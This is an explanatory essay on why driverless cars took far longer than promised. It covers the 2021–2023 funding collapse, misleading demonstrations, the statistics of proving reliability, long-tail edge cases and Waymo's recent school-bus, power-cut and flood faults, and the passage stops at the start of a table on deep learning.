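From 2021 to 2023, funding fell by 77% for driverless vehicles and by 27% for AI as a whole. Funding for robots built for one industry, such as warehouses or hospitals, fell by about a third. If annual funding for driverless vehicles had fallen by a similar percentage, it would have dropped by about $3 billion. It actually dropped by $7.5 billion, so the general downturn explains less than half of the fall.

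Robotaxis fared even worse than the totals show, because F-Prime reports that 80% of the 2023 money went to self-driving trucks. That left less than half a billion dollars for passenger cars and delivery vehicles together. Driverless companies' share of all venture funding for robotics fell from about 70% in 2019 to less than 30% in 2023, according to F-Prime's *State of Robotics in 2024* (2024). F-Prime blames too much technological ambition and too little attention to whether the business could make money.

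In 2024 the total recovered to $8.4 billion, excluding Cruise, but most of the money went to one company. F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2026) shows that Waymo raised $5.6 billion of it in a single round, while all the other companies shared $2.8 billion.

These figures don't cover everything that companies spent. F-Prime's totals for 2019 to 2022 add up to about $30 billion, less than a third of the $100 billion that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for the decade. The larger figure also includes earlier years, Asia, and carmakers' and technology companies' spending on their own projects. The fall in investment can almost disappear if "autonomous" technology is defined broadly enough. In McKinsey's *Looking under the hood*, investment in the category holds up after 2022, but the category includes chipmakers and driver assistance. One of its largest recent deals is the $5 billion stock market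 listing of the chip designer Arm.

The Bloomberg journalist David Welch concluded that radical technology is safer with daring venture capitalists than with impatient stock traders, according to Planetizen's *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Hits a Bump in the Road* (2022). The funding figures don't support this very well. Venture capitalists cut their spending by more than three quarters in two years, while Waymo survived under Alphabet, a listed company that had the money to wait.

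### Was this an AI winter?

Oreskovic called the downturn a winter and compared it to AI's winter in the 1970s. The comparison is fair for funding and jobs at driverless companies. Argo alone had employed more than 2,000 people, and Planetizen describes other companies cutting budgets and losing executives. In January 2023, Mobility Engineering's *The Navigator* reported that funding for the sector had mostly disappeared. Progress on the cars continued, though. Waymo kept its driverless service in Phoenix running throughout and announced a move into Los Angeles the month Argo closed.

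AI as a whole had a milder downturn. Private investment fell in both 2022 and 2023, but in 2023 it was still 50% higher than in 2020. Driving had become a much smaller part of it. In 2018–19, autonomous vehicles received $7.7 billion, or 9.9% of the total, more than any other use of AI, according to *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report*. In 2020 they received $4.5 billion, second to drug development, as *AI for Business Is Booming* reports. By 2022 they received $1.34 billion out of $91.9 billion, or 1.5%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. Stanford's editions define investment differently and count fewer driverless companies than F-Prime does, so the decline in driving's share is more reliable than the exact percentages.

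Much of the rest of AI also lost funding. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) attracted $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times as much as the year before. Without it, private AI investment would have fallen by about 30% that year. The field avoided a much deeper slump because a new use of deep learning became popular as investors were abandoning several older ones.

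Employment in AI grew over the same period. Between 2016 and 2023, the share of LinkedIn members who worked in AI or listed AI skills rose by 188% in Canada, 169% in Germany and 41% in France, according to Stanford HAI. Some people who left driverless companies stayed in related work. F-Prime notes that experienced founders moved to robots that could reach the market sooner.

There is less evidence on research output. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 300% between 1998 and 2018, according to VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019). This shows that AI research was thriving when the retreat began. But the count stops in the year of the Uber crash and doesn't separate driving from other subjects, so it doesn't show how research on driving fared afterward.

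### The winter that Piekniewski expected

Some people thought that the trouble with driverless cars would hurt the rest of AI too. Two months after Herzberg's death, the computer vision researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in a widely read essay, *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), that deep learning's flaws were most visible in driving because driving was a real-world application. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported similar worries among scientists. The carmakers had made their promises in public, so breaking them could discredit the whole field.

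Piekniewski's evidence about cars was good. In the full essay, which VentureBeat republished as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he noted that test cars using Nvidia's system could not go ten miles without a person taking over, and that Tesla had failed to deliver a promised coast-to-coast drive. In October, he rightly doubted in *AI winter* (2018) that Tesla's next computer would make its cars fully autonomous.

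Piekniewski's evidence about the rest of AI was weaker. He noted that Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, posted on Twitter 0.8 times a day in 2016 but less than 0.3 times a day in early 2018. His more serious argument was about scale. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. He wrote that a network a thousand times larger would "apparently not" be qualitatively better. He observed that image networks had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times AlexNet's computing power. He thought more computing would bring little without at least ten times as much data, which researchers could get only from simulated games.

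Language models soon proved Piekniewski wrong. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. It could translate, answer questions and write passable essays without separate training for each task. It was trained to predict the next piece of ordinary text, which needs no labeling because the text itself contains the right answer. Piekniewski had come close to this idea. He complained that a network trained only to choose driving actions learns too little from each image, and proposed that it should also predict all of its sensory input.

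He gave no date for the winter, comparing it to a stock market crash that is almost certain to come at some point, so his forecast can't be strictly refuted. But he expected the winter "perhaps sooner rather than later", and after more than eight years it has not come.

His mistake was to treat one product as a test of the whole method. Investors can leave a field because its product will take too long to earn money, as they did with Argo, even if the method behind it still works. The success of language models doesn't show that driverless cars were close to profitable in 2022 or that investors were wrong to leave. The Fortune newsletter in which Oreskovic announced a winter for self-driving cars also reported that two generative AI startups, Stability AI and Jasper, had just raised a total of $226 million. Argo closed eight days later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after that.

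## Why did good demonstrations mislead people?

Researchers had been demonstrating self-driving cars for about thirty years by the time carmakers announced their dates. Some demonstrations were very good, and people who had ridden in the cars had better reason for optimism than people who had only read a press release. But a car can drive flawlessly for half an hour long before it is reliable enough to carry the public, and a passenger has almost no way to tell whether it is that reliable.

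### Thirty years of good drives

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, mentioned it as an early example in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 1989, more than twenty years before the deep learning boom, the university's researchers road-tested a neural network called ALVINN in a converted Army ambulance, according to Roos, writing for History.

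Carnegie Mellon's best-known demonstration began on July 23, 1995, when Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem set off from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a modified Pontiac minivan. The minivan steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles (Carnegie Mellon, 2015). Its program used video images to find the road and steer, while the two researchers operated the throttle and brake (Carnegie Mellon, *Navlab 5*). The trip therefore proved that a computer could keep a car on the road across a continent, but it didn't test whether a computer could decide when to stop, which Uber's car failed to do in Tempe 23 years later.

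Later in 1995 a German car, VaMP, drove more than 1,600 kilometers with a computer controlling both speed and steering. It reached 180 kilometers per hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* describes the drive as partly a response to the American one and as a way to collect statistics on the system's performance.

Pomerleau's success doesn't seem to have made him overconfident. In 2015 he recalled that his team had expected fully autonomous driving to take another 10 to 20 years. Those 20 years had passed, and he now thought commercial vehicles were probably five or ten years away. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. His 2015 forecast was more accurate than those of most executives at the time, although a range is easier to get right than a single date.

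Google's demonstration was much more demanding. In early 2009 its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, challenged the engineers on their new self-driving project to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, spread across the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Lake Tahoe, without human intervention. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) reports that the team finished the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. The cars had shown that they could cover long stretches of difficult public roads without help, but Waymo took another ten years to open a driverless service.

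A good demonstration misled even Karpathy, an expert in computer vision. In 2013 or 2014 (he has given both years), a friend on Google's self-driving project took him for a ride of about 30 minutes in an early version of the car, on the streets and highways around Palo Alto. Nobody had to intervene, and his reaction was that "self-driving is imminent" (Electrek, 2025).

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. It opens with the caption, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Musk promoted it by writing "Tesla drives itself". In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how his team had made the video. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that the team had mapped the route in three dimensions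 beforehand and that drivers took over during test runs. A test car hit a fence while the team was trying to show it parking itself. Tesla and Musk didn't mention the mistakes or the crash in the video or in public comments, according to Fortune (2023).

Elluswamy said the video's purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system", and that it did not show what Tesla's customers could use in 2016. Most demonstrations can prove only that something is possible to build. But Tesla presented that possibility as an existing product, when the cars on sale couldn't stop at a red light by themselves.

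### What a clean run can prove

Suppose that a car has the same small probability *p* of failing on every mile, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it drives *n* miles without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the worst failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than this, driving *n* miles without a failure would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

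By this rule, 1,000 clean miles rule out only failure rates worse than about one in 333 miles. A taxi that drives 150 miles a day at that rate would fail every two or three days. If Karpathy's ride covered 15 miles, it rules out only failure rates worse than about one in five miles. A car that needed one intervention every 13 miles, Uber's target, would complete a 15-mile ride without help about 30% of the time.

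Fatal crashes are much rarer than interventions, so measuring their rate takes many more miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many with the formula *C* = 1 − *R*^*n*, where *R* is the chance of driving a mile without a failure, *n* is the number of miles driven without one, and *C* is the level of confidence. With *C* at 95%, this is the same equation as above. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, less than half of one percent of the requirement.

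The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for a fleet that does have fatal crashes. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

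Proving a modest improvement takes even longer. If the cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require more than 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars 518 years. If the improvement were only 5%, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years.

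Injuries and crashes are more common, so a company can measure them sooner. The table gives the miles in each case and, in brackets, how long 100 cars would take to drive them.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no worse than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
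| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before they release their cars. They recommend adding other methods, such as simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot programs, but expect some uncertainty to remain. They also point out that the safety of human drivers changes over time. The death rate in 1994 was 1.73 per 100 million miles, more than 50% higher than in 2013.

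The number of years needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company would then have to put that many cars on the road before anyone knew how safe they were. Kalra called widespread deployment "the true test" and warned that it might never happen if regulators set the safety standard too high.

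In a mailing-list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) argued that RAND had emphasized the wrong measure. He thought crashes might matter more than deaths, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could provide enough evidence on crashes in a year. Counting crashes is a good way to find out early whether a car crashes too often, but it is less good for predicting deaths, because a machine's crashes may not have the same mix of minor and severe ones as a person's. For example, a car might almost never scrape a parked van but very occasionally fail to brake for someone crossing the road.

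### Chosen routes, repeated attempts and rescues

The 3/*n* rule also assumes the miles are a fair sample of the driving the car will have to do. In a demonstration they almost never are, so the true failure rate can be well above the bound.

The people who run a demonstration usually choose the route. To its credit, Google deliberately picked hard routes, but its engineers still knew where the car would go. Tesla's team mapped its route in advance. Taxi customers want to go to many places, including some that nobody has prepared for.

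A team can also keep trying until a run succeeds. Big Think's *Cars That Drive Themselves* quotes a 2010 press report that Google's cars had driven 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 "with only occasional human control". The more impressive figure, 1,000 miles, is less than 1% of the other. Carnegie Mellon (2010) likewise reported more than 1,000 miles with no intervention.

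Suppose, for example, that Google's cars needed help once every 50 miles on average. Any given attempt at a 100-mile route would then have had about a 13% chance of success. If the engineers had gone back to the start after every intervention, they would have driven about 330 miles, on average, for each route they completed, and about 3,300 miles for all ten. The project drove more than forty times that distance. Its 1,000 clean miles are therefore compatible with a failure rate more than six times as high as the 3/*n* bound of one in 333. (Google's cars may have been much better than this. The clean runs alone can't settle it.)

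Safety drivers also make the record look better. By April 2016, Google's cars had been in more than a dozen accidents, and Google said that people had caused all of them. But according to Fortune (2016), its test drivers had also prevented the cars from causing 13 more. Anyone who saw only the accident record would have missed these and concluded that the cars had never been at fault.

Companies report takeovers by safety drivers as "disengagements", and people often read a low rate as a sign of reliability. But each company sets its own definition. One might count every time a driver takes the wheel, and another only the times when it judges that safety required it. The count also depends on the driver. With the same software, a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one, for example near cyclists whom the car would have passed safely. Drivers also have a reason to hesitate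 before taking over if their company rewards low counts. Road conditions matter too, because a car needs less help on wide suburban roads than in a busy city center. Disengagements can show whether one company's software is improving if the streets and rules stay the same, but they are a poor way to compare companies.

The share of the distance that a car drives itself can also make it seem as though little work remains, because it doesn't show how often a person had to take over. The 98% from the 1995 crossing could describe a single 50-mile detour or a hundred half-mile spells of human steering, roughly one every 30 miles.

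Even an empty driver's seat doesn't show that a car drives without human help, because staff elsewhere may be helping. Karpathy told Patel that driverless companies hadn't really removed the person but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation, and remote assistants do much less than a safety driver. But judging a driverless ride still requires knowing how often the car needed their help.

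### What a demonstration is good for

A single success can prove that something is possible. In 2009 it was unclear whether a car could drive itself on ordinary roads at all, and X, Alphabet's research lab, says the project's first task was to prove that it could. Completing the ten routes proved this and gave Google a good reason to continue, but it gave little basis for estimating how long the rest of the work would take. Waymo drew a similar lesson in 2020, when it wrote that demonstration videos are fun to make and that the real challenge is to deliver millions of rides safely.

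Karpathy came to the same view after five years at Tesla. In a June 2025 talk, he put it as "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", as quoted by Wang (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*. In programming, "any" returns true if at least one result in a list is a success, and "all" returns true only if every one is. In his interview with Patel, he said he is now "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations, especially those prepared just to show him. He thinks somewhat better of a demonstration he can interact with, because he can try things its makers didn't plan for.

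A demonstration also becomes weaker evidence as the tools improve. Google's engineers spent about a year and a half on their ten routes. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described a much easier way to start. An engineer can take an existing AI model that handles images and text and train it further to produce a path for the car instead of sentences. Dolgov said the result drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. A newcomer could therefore give a good demonstration today after doing very little of the work that took Waymo so long.

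A demonstration can mislead people even without a safety driver. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in a Google car from a park to a doctor's office, on what X calls the first fully self-driving trip on public roads. The car had no steering wheel or pedals, so he couldn't have taken over even if he had been able to see. This was much stronger evidence than a ride with a safety driver, because Google had to trust the car with a passenger's life. But Google made the trip only a few times, on a fixed route.

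Better evidence comes from ordinary use, in which passengers decide where and when to travel and nobody in the car can take over the driving. The company also has to count every failure, including trips it refused and times remote staff stepped in. The 3/*n* rule and RAND's calculations then apply to a long record with little correction. Waymo's driverless service has since begun to produce such a record.

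### Demonstrations that soon became products

A good demonstration does not always take a decade to become a product. Karpathy limits his argument to work in which failure has serious consequences, and says that many jobs may not be like that. Dolgov thinks the simple system he described might be enough for driver assistance, because a person is still watching the road and the required reliability is "drastically lower". When the customer acts as the safety driver, a good demonstration is much closer to a finished product.

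Programmers could use coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software, while the agents were still fairly unreliable. They could read the code, run it and throw it away if it was wrong, so a bad attempt usually wasted only a few minutes. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. In October, Karpathy called it and OpenAI's Codex "miraculous technology" that hadn't existed a year earlier, and he expected huge demand.

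Karpathy expects the gap between demonstration and product to be more like the one in driving when companies and their customers depend on the software, since one mistake could expose the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He doesn't think this applies to casual projects, where mistakes hardly matter.

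## Why do rare situations take so long to master?

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But they had handled several familiar hazards badly over the previous year.

### A school bus, a power cut, a flood and a collision

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta did not stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to NHTSA (2025), the US regulator of vehicle safety. School buses are common, but the rule for them conflicts with the usual one. A car that has stopped for another vehicle normally goes once its own lane is clear. When a school bus stops on a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to wait, even if nothing is in the way. State rules differ for wider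 and divided roads, as Education Week (2026) explains. Drivers break these laws an estimated 42 million times a year, so recordings of human driving contain many bad examples.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in Waymo's software that made cars stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then drive on before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported another violation on January 12, 2026. The district had counted 24 violations by the middle of that month, according to School Transportation News.

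The January 12 car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights on major roads, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) recounts. Waymo already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But the cars sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that they should go, and so many requests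 came in at once that a backlog formed and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure. One stopped car is a nuisance, but many can block main roads. Stopping worked at a single dark intersection but caused trouble when there were so many dark intersections on the same day. Waymo later changed its software so that cars would cross such intersections "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

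Nearly all wet roads are safe to drive on, so a system trained on ordinary driving will tend to slow down for water and carry on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault of this kind in Waymo's cars, which on faster roads might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. A confused car can generally fall back on stopping on a city street, but stopping in the middle of freeway traffic is dangerous, as Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke points out in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Waymo* (2025).

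At the scene of a collision, a police officer may wave cars through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road. The officer's instructions override traffic law, so a car can't rely on the law alone to work out what to do. Vanhoucke says people signal with the whole body, not just the hands, and may direct traffic with flashlights at night. Several emergency vehicles in one place may mean the car should choose another street. Roadworks also change the usual rules. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they might drive into closed construction zones on freeways.

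### How ordinary things make rare situations

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, even if it is common in the world. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently not trained on scenes with rain or construction, in which people wear yellow.

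More data would probably fix that fault, but combinations of familiar objects are harder. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes consist of a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set contains.

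A thousand ordinary things can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations need no special response, but engineers can't check them all to find the ones that do.

Koopman compares the gaps in training data to a lottery. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably never see a grand-prize winner, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile and important. Statisticians call this kind of long tail "heavy" because its rare events are together too likely to ignore.

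### A model of the long tail

Suppose that kinds of driving situations are ranked from most common to rarest, and that the *k*-th kind occurs *C*/*k*^*a* times per mile. Here *C* is the rate of the most common kind, and *a* determines how quickly the rates fall. With *a* = 2, the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. With *a* = 1.5, it is about a thirtieth as common, so the tail of rare situations is heavier.

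Suppose also that the system handles the *K* commonest kinds perfectly and fails at all the rest. Its failure rate is the sum of the rates of all the kinds after *K*. If *a* is greater than 1 and *K* is large, this is approximately

failure rate ≈ *C*/(*a* − 1) × *K*^−(*a* − 1)

To cut the failure rate tenfold, engineers have to multiply *K* by 10^(1/(*a* − 1)). That means ten times as many kinds when *a* = 2, and a hundred times as many when *a* = 1.5.

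They also have to find these kinds of situation. A kind that occurs once in *M* miles takes about *M* miles to find. The chance of meeting it at least once is 63% after *M* miles and 95% after 3*M*. The *K*-th kind occurs once in *K*^*a*/*C* miles, so cutting failures tenfold multiplies the miles needed by 10^(*a*/(*a* − 1)), which is 100 for *a* = 2 and 1,000 for *a* = 1.5.

Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine" of reliability, because it turns 99% success into 99.9%. The table shows how much the work grows with each nine, with a lighter tail, *a* = 3, for comparison.

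| What has to grow | *a* = 3 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds mastered, for one more nine | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| Miles to find them, for one more nine | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Kinds mastered, for three more nines | 32 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| Miles to find them, for three more nines | 32,000 times | 1 million times | 1 billion times |

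For example, suppose *a* is 2 and the most common kind of situation occurs once a mile. A system that has mastered 1,000 kinds fails about once in 1,000 miles, and the rarest kind it has mastered occurs once in a million miles. To fail only once in 10,000 miles, it has to master 10,000 kinds, the rarest of which occurs once in 100 million miles.

The exponents are only illustrative, and the model leaves a lot out. It counts a clumsy stop and a fatal crash as the same failure, and it assumes that a system always fails at anything it hasn't mastered. But it explains how a company can keep fixing faults at a steady pace while its failure rate falls more and more slowly.

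### What a large fleet finds

A company can find rare situations sooner by running more cars. Vanhoucke said on the podcast Unsupervised Learning (*Distinguished Engineer at Waymo Vincent Vanhoucke Unpacks the Breakthroughs and Bottlenecks*, 2025) that roughly every week or month, Waymo's fleet encounters an event that a driver would see once in a lifetime.

His estimate is easy to check. Waymo was then providing more than 150,000 trips a week. Koopman assumes five miles a trip in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, which would make 750,000 miles a week. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* counts 50 million miles as roughly 70 human driving lifetimes, or about 700,000 miles each. So the fleet was driving about one human driving lifetime a week.

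At that rate, it would meet an event that occurs once in 100 million miles about every two and a half years. A bigger fleet would meet it more often, but would put more passengers at risk before anyone found a fix. Extra miles also bring diminishing returns. Waymo's driverless total grew from 50 million miles to 200 million. If its engineers had only fixed the problems the cars met, failures per mile in the model would have halved for *a* = 2 and fallen by 37% for *a* = 1.5.

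*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a NASA workshop talk, gives a starker example. Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and each drives a billion miles in testing. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. It meets every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. It also meets about 1,000 surprises, but they are nearly all different and cover only 1% of the kinds. After the engineers fix these, the car still meets a surprise once in 1.01 million miles.

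Before the fixes, both cars have the same safety record, but engineers could tell which one they had by checking how often the same surprise came up twice.

Koopman named this problem the heavy tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that a company might never reach acceptable safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. The car would also need to detect surprises, so that it could stay safe without knowing exactly what to do. In a newer essay, he says he thinks companies will easily need a decade to catch enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if they ever do.

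Waymo's crash record is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of this slow progress. Vanhoucke said in 2025 that its cars had about 88% fewer accidents with severe injuries than human drivers in similar places. A car can lack a good response to thousands of rare situations and still injure few people if it usually stops when it meets one.

### The march of nines

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy described progress as a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. This is an impression rather than a measurement, because he was unsure of the number and didn't say whether he was counting trips, miles or something else.

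Even at a constant pace, matching human drivers would take years. Patel's figure for human drivers is one mistake every 400,000 miles. (He equates this with seven years of driving, but at 700,000 miles per lifetime it would take most people decades.) Improving from Uber's old target of 13 miles between interventions to 400,000 requires about four and a half nines, which would take between seven and a half and eleven years at Tesla's pace. The comparison is rough, since many interventions prevent nothing worse than an awkward stop, but it makes a ten-year delay look unsurprising.

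Karpathy's rule doesn't fit the simplest version of the long-tail model, in which every kind of situation needs its own fix. With *a* = 2, adding a nine by going from 1,000 kinds to 10,000 takes 9,000 fixes, and the next nine takes 90,000. For the work to stay constant, each fix would have to cover ten times as many kinds as a fix did one nine earlier. With *a* = 1.5, it would have to cover a hundred times as many. So the system has to generalize, using what it learned from some situations to handle new ones.

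Reducing the work each fix takes would help too. Waymo uses an AI "critic" to search its driving records for bad behavior, and other software to label the data for retraining. But the work per fix would have to fall tenfold with each added nine of reliability, and easier fixes alone wouldn't make new situations turn up sooner.

Generalization is most plausible where many situations call for the same response. A car can steer around a mattress or a refrigerator without telling them apart, so one well-trained response can cover thousands of objects. Generalization is harder where things that look alike call for different responses. Vanhoucke gives the example of snow on the road, which a car should usually drive through, but it should never try to drive through a rock of the same size. Koopman's two stop signs are another example, as are local customs, such as the chairs people in some cities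 put out to reserve a parking space.

A system may also generalize by using knowledge from outside driving. Vanhoucke says Google's Gemini model can recognize a photograph of an accident scene without special training. Patel suggested that AI developers now get much of this common sense without having to build it, but Karpathy doubted that they were getting "magical generalization completely out of the box".

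Even a fix for a specific situation, such as meeting a stopped school bus, may not work every time. Another Waymo passed a stopped bus in Austin on March 25, 2026 (Talk1370, 2026), months after the software update. Koopman cites a Wired article from that month about a school district's failed attempt to help train the cars. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor readings to driving decisions, so engineers can't easily tell which data would correct a recurring error. Waymo says it doesn't rely on a pure version of this method and has a separate system that checks every proposed path.

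### What simulation adds and misses

Engineers can simulate situations instead of waiting for every one to happen on a real road. In Phoenix, Waymo observed someone driving at about 90 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone. Saswat Panigrahi of Waymo explains in McKinsey's *‘The inflection point has arrived’* that engineers could then vary the speeds of all the vehicles in a simulation, and add rain or darkness. He says that most of Waymo's discoveries and improvements have come directly from simulation.

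The simplest kind of simulation replays a recording. This is of limited use, because if the simulated Waymo brakes earlier than the real one did, the other cars still move exactly as they did in the recording. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars respond, so a driver who cuts across three lanes may brake when the Waymo does, and the engineers can see what happens next.

Waymo also simulates events it hopes never to see, such as a pile-up directly ahead. After a real incident, its engineers may rerun the scene in simulation with a drunk driver who reacts more slowly. In terms of the long-tail model, one encounter on the road can yield many related situations, each of which would take millions of miles of driving to meet.

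But somebody has to think of the family of situations first, because simulation, as Koopman objected in 2018, "only tests things you have thought of". The San Francisco power cut is a good example. A simulated car at a dark intersection would probably have passed the test, because real cars crossed thousands of them. To find the fault, engineers would have had to simulate the remote staff as well, receiving far more requests than they could answer. Waymo agrees that simulation isn't enough, and says that driving with nobody in the car reveals new situations that simulations can miss.

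Generative AI can now produce synthetic scenes as training data. Koopman expects this to help with some rare combinations but not to solve the problem, because the generator has its own statistical limits. A synthetic scene also doesn't show how often the real situation occurs. Without knowing that, engineers can't tell whether they have removed a large part of the remaining risk or a tiny one.

### Asking a person for help

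Remote assistance lets a company put cars on the road before the cars have mastered rare situations. Koopman thinks robotaxis couldn't operate in general use without it, and he doesn't object to it if companies do it safely. The car has to recognize that it needs help, which is difficult because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs a good view of the scene, including what happened just before, and enough time and control to resolve the problem.

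The assistant can also be wrong, as in Austin on January 12, or too slow, as in San Francisco. Koopman warns that a hurricane or earthquake could cause the same kind of surge, and says companies should plan for one.

### Why driving punishes rare errors

Coding agents were useful while still fairly unreliable, but a driverless taxi couldn't be. In Wing's *Waymo’s Vincent Vanhoucke on Embedding AI into Physical Systems* (2025), Vanhoucke attributes the difference to whether a product's typical performance or its exceptions matter more. If an AI assistant gives a programmer the right answer 90% of the time instead of 80%, it has clearly improved. For a system that acts with nobody checking, he says, the problem is what happens when it goes wrong.

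A driving system also has very little time to decide, and it can't undo a collision if it chooses wrong. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 95 feet every second. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, so asking for help works only when the car can safely wait. Waymo's vision-language models, which use general knowledge to interpret images, are the part of its system best suited to unfamiliar scenes. But they are too slow to control the car, so they supply hints to faster software that does.

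Human drivers also set a high standard. They have few fatal crashes per mile, and they cope fairly well with things they have never seen. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. There was room to drive between them, but he slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. No one had trained him for this. A car that drove on would have dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner too.

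People also make many mistakes, as the 42 million school bus violations suggest. But each driver's bad habits affect only one car at a time. Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles because they all ran the same software.

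## Was it deep learning that stalled?

The long tail makes driving hard for any method, so the missed dates alone don't show that deep learning was a poor one. The delay has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts different evidence.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Deep learning generalizes poorly | Learned systems keep failing outside their training data, even with much more data and computing power |
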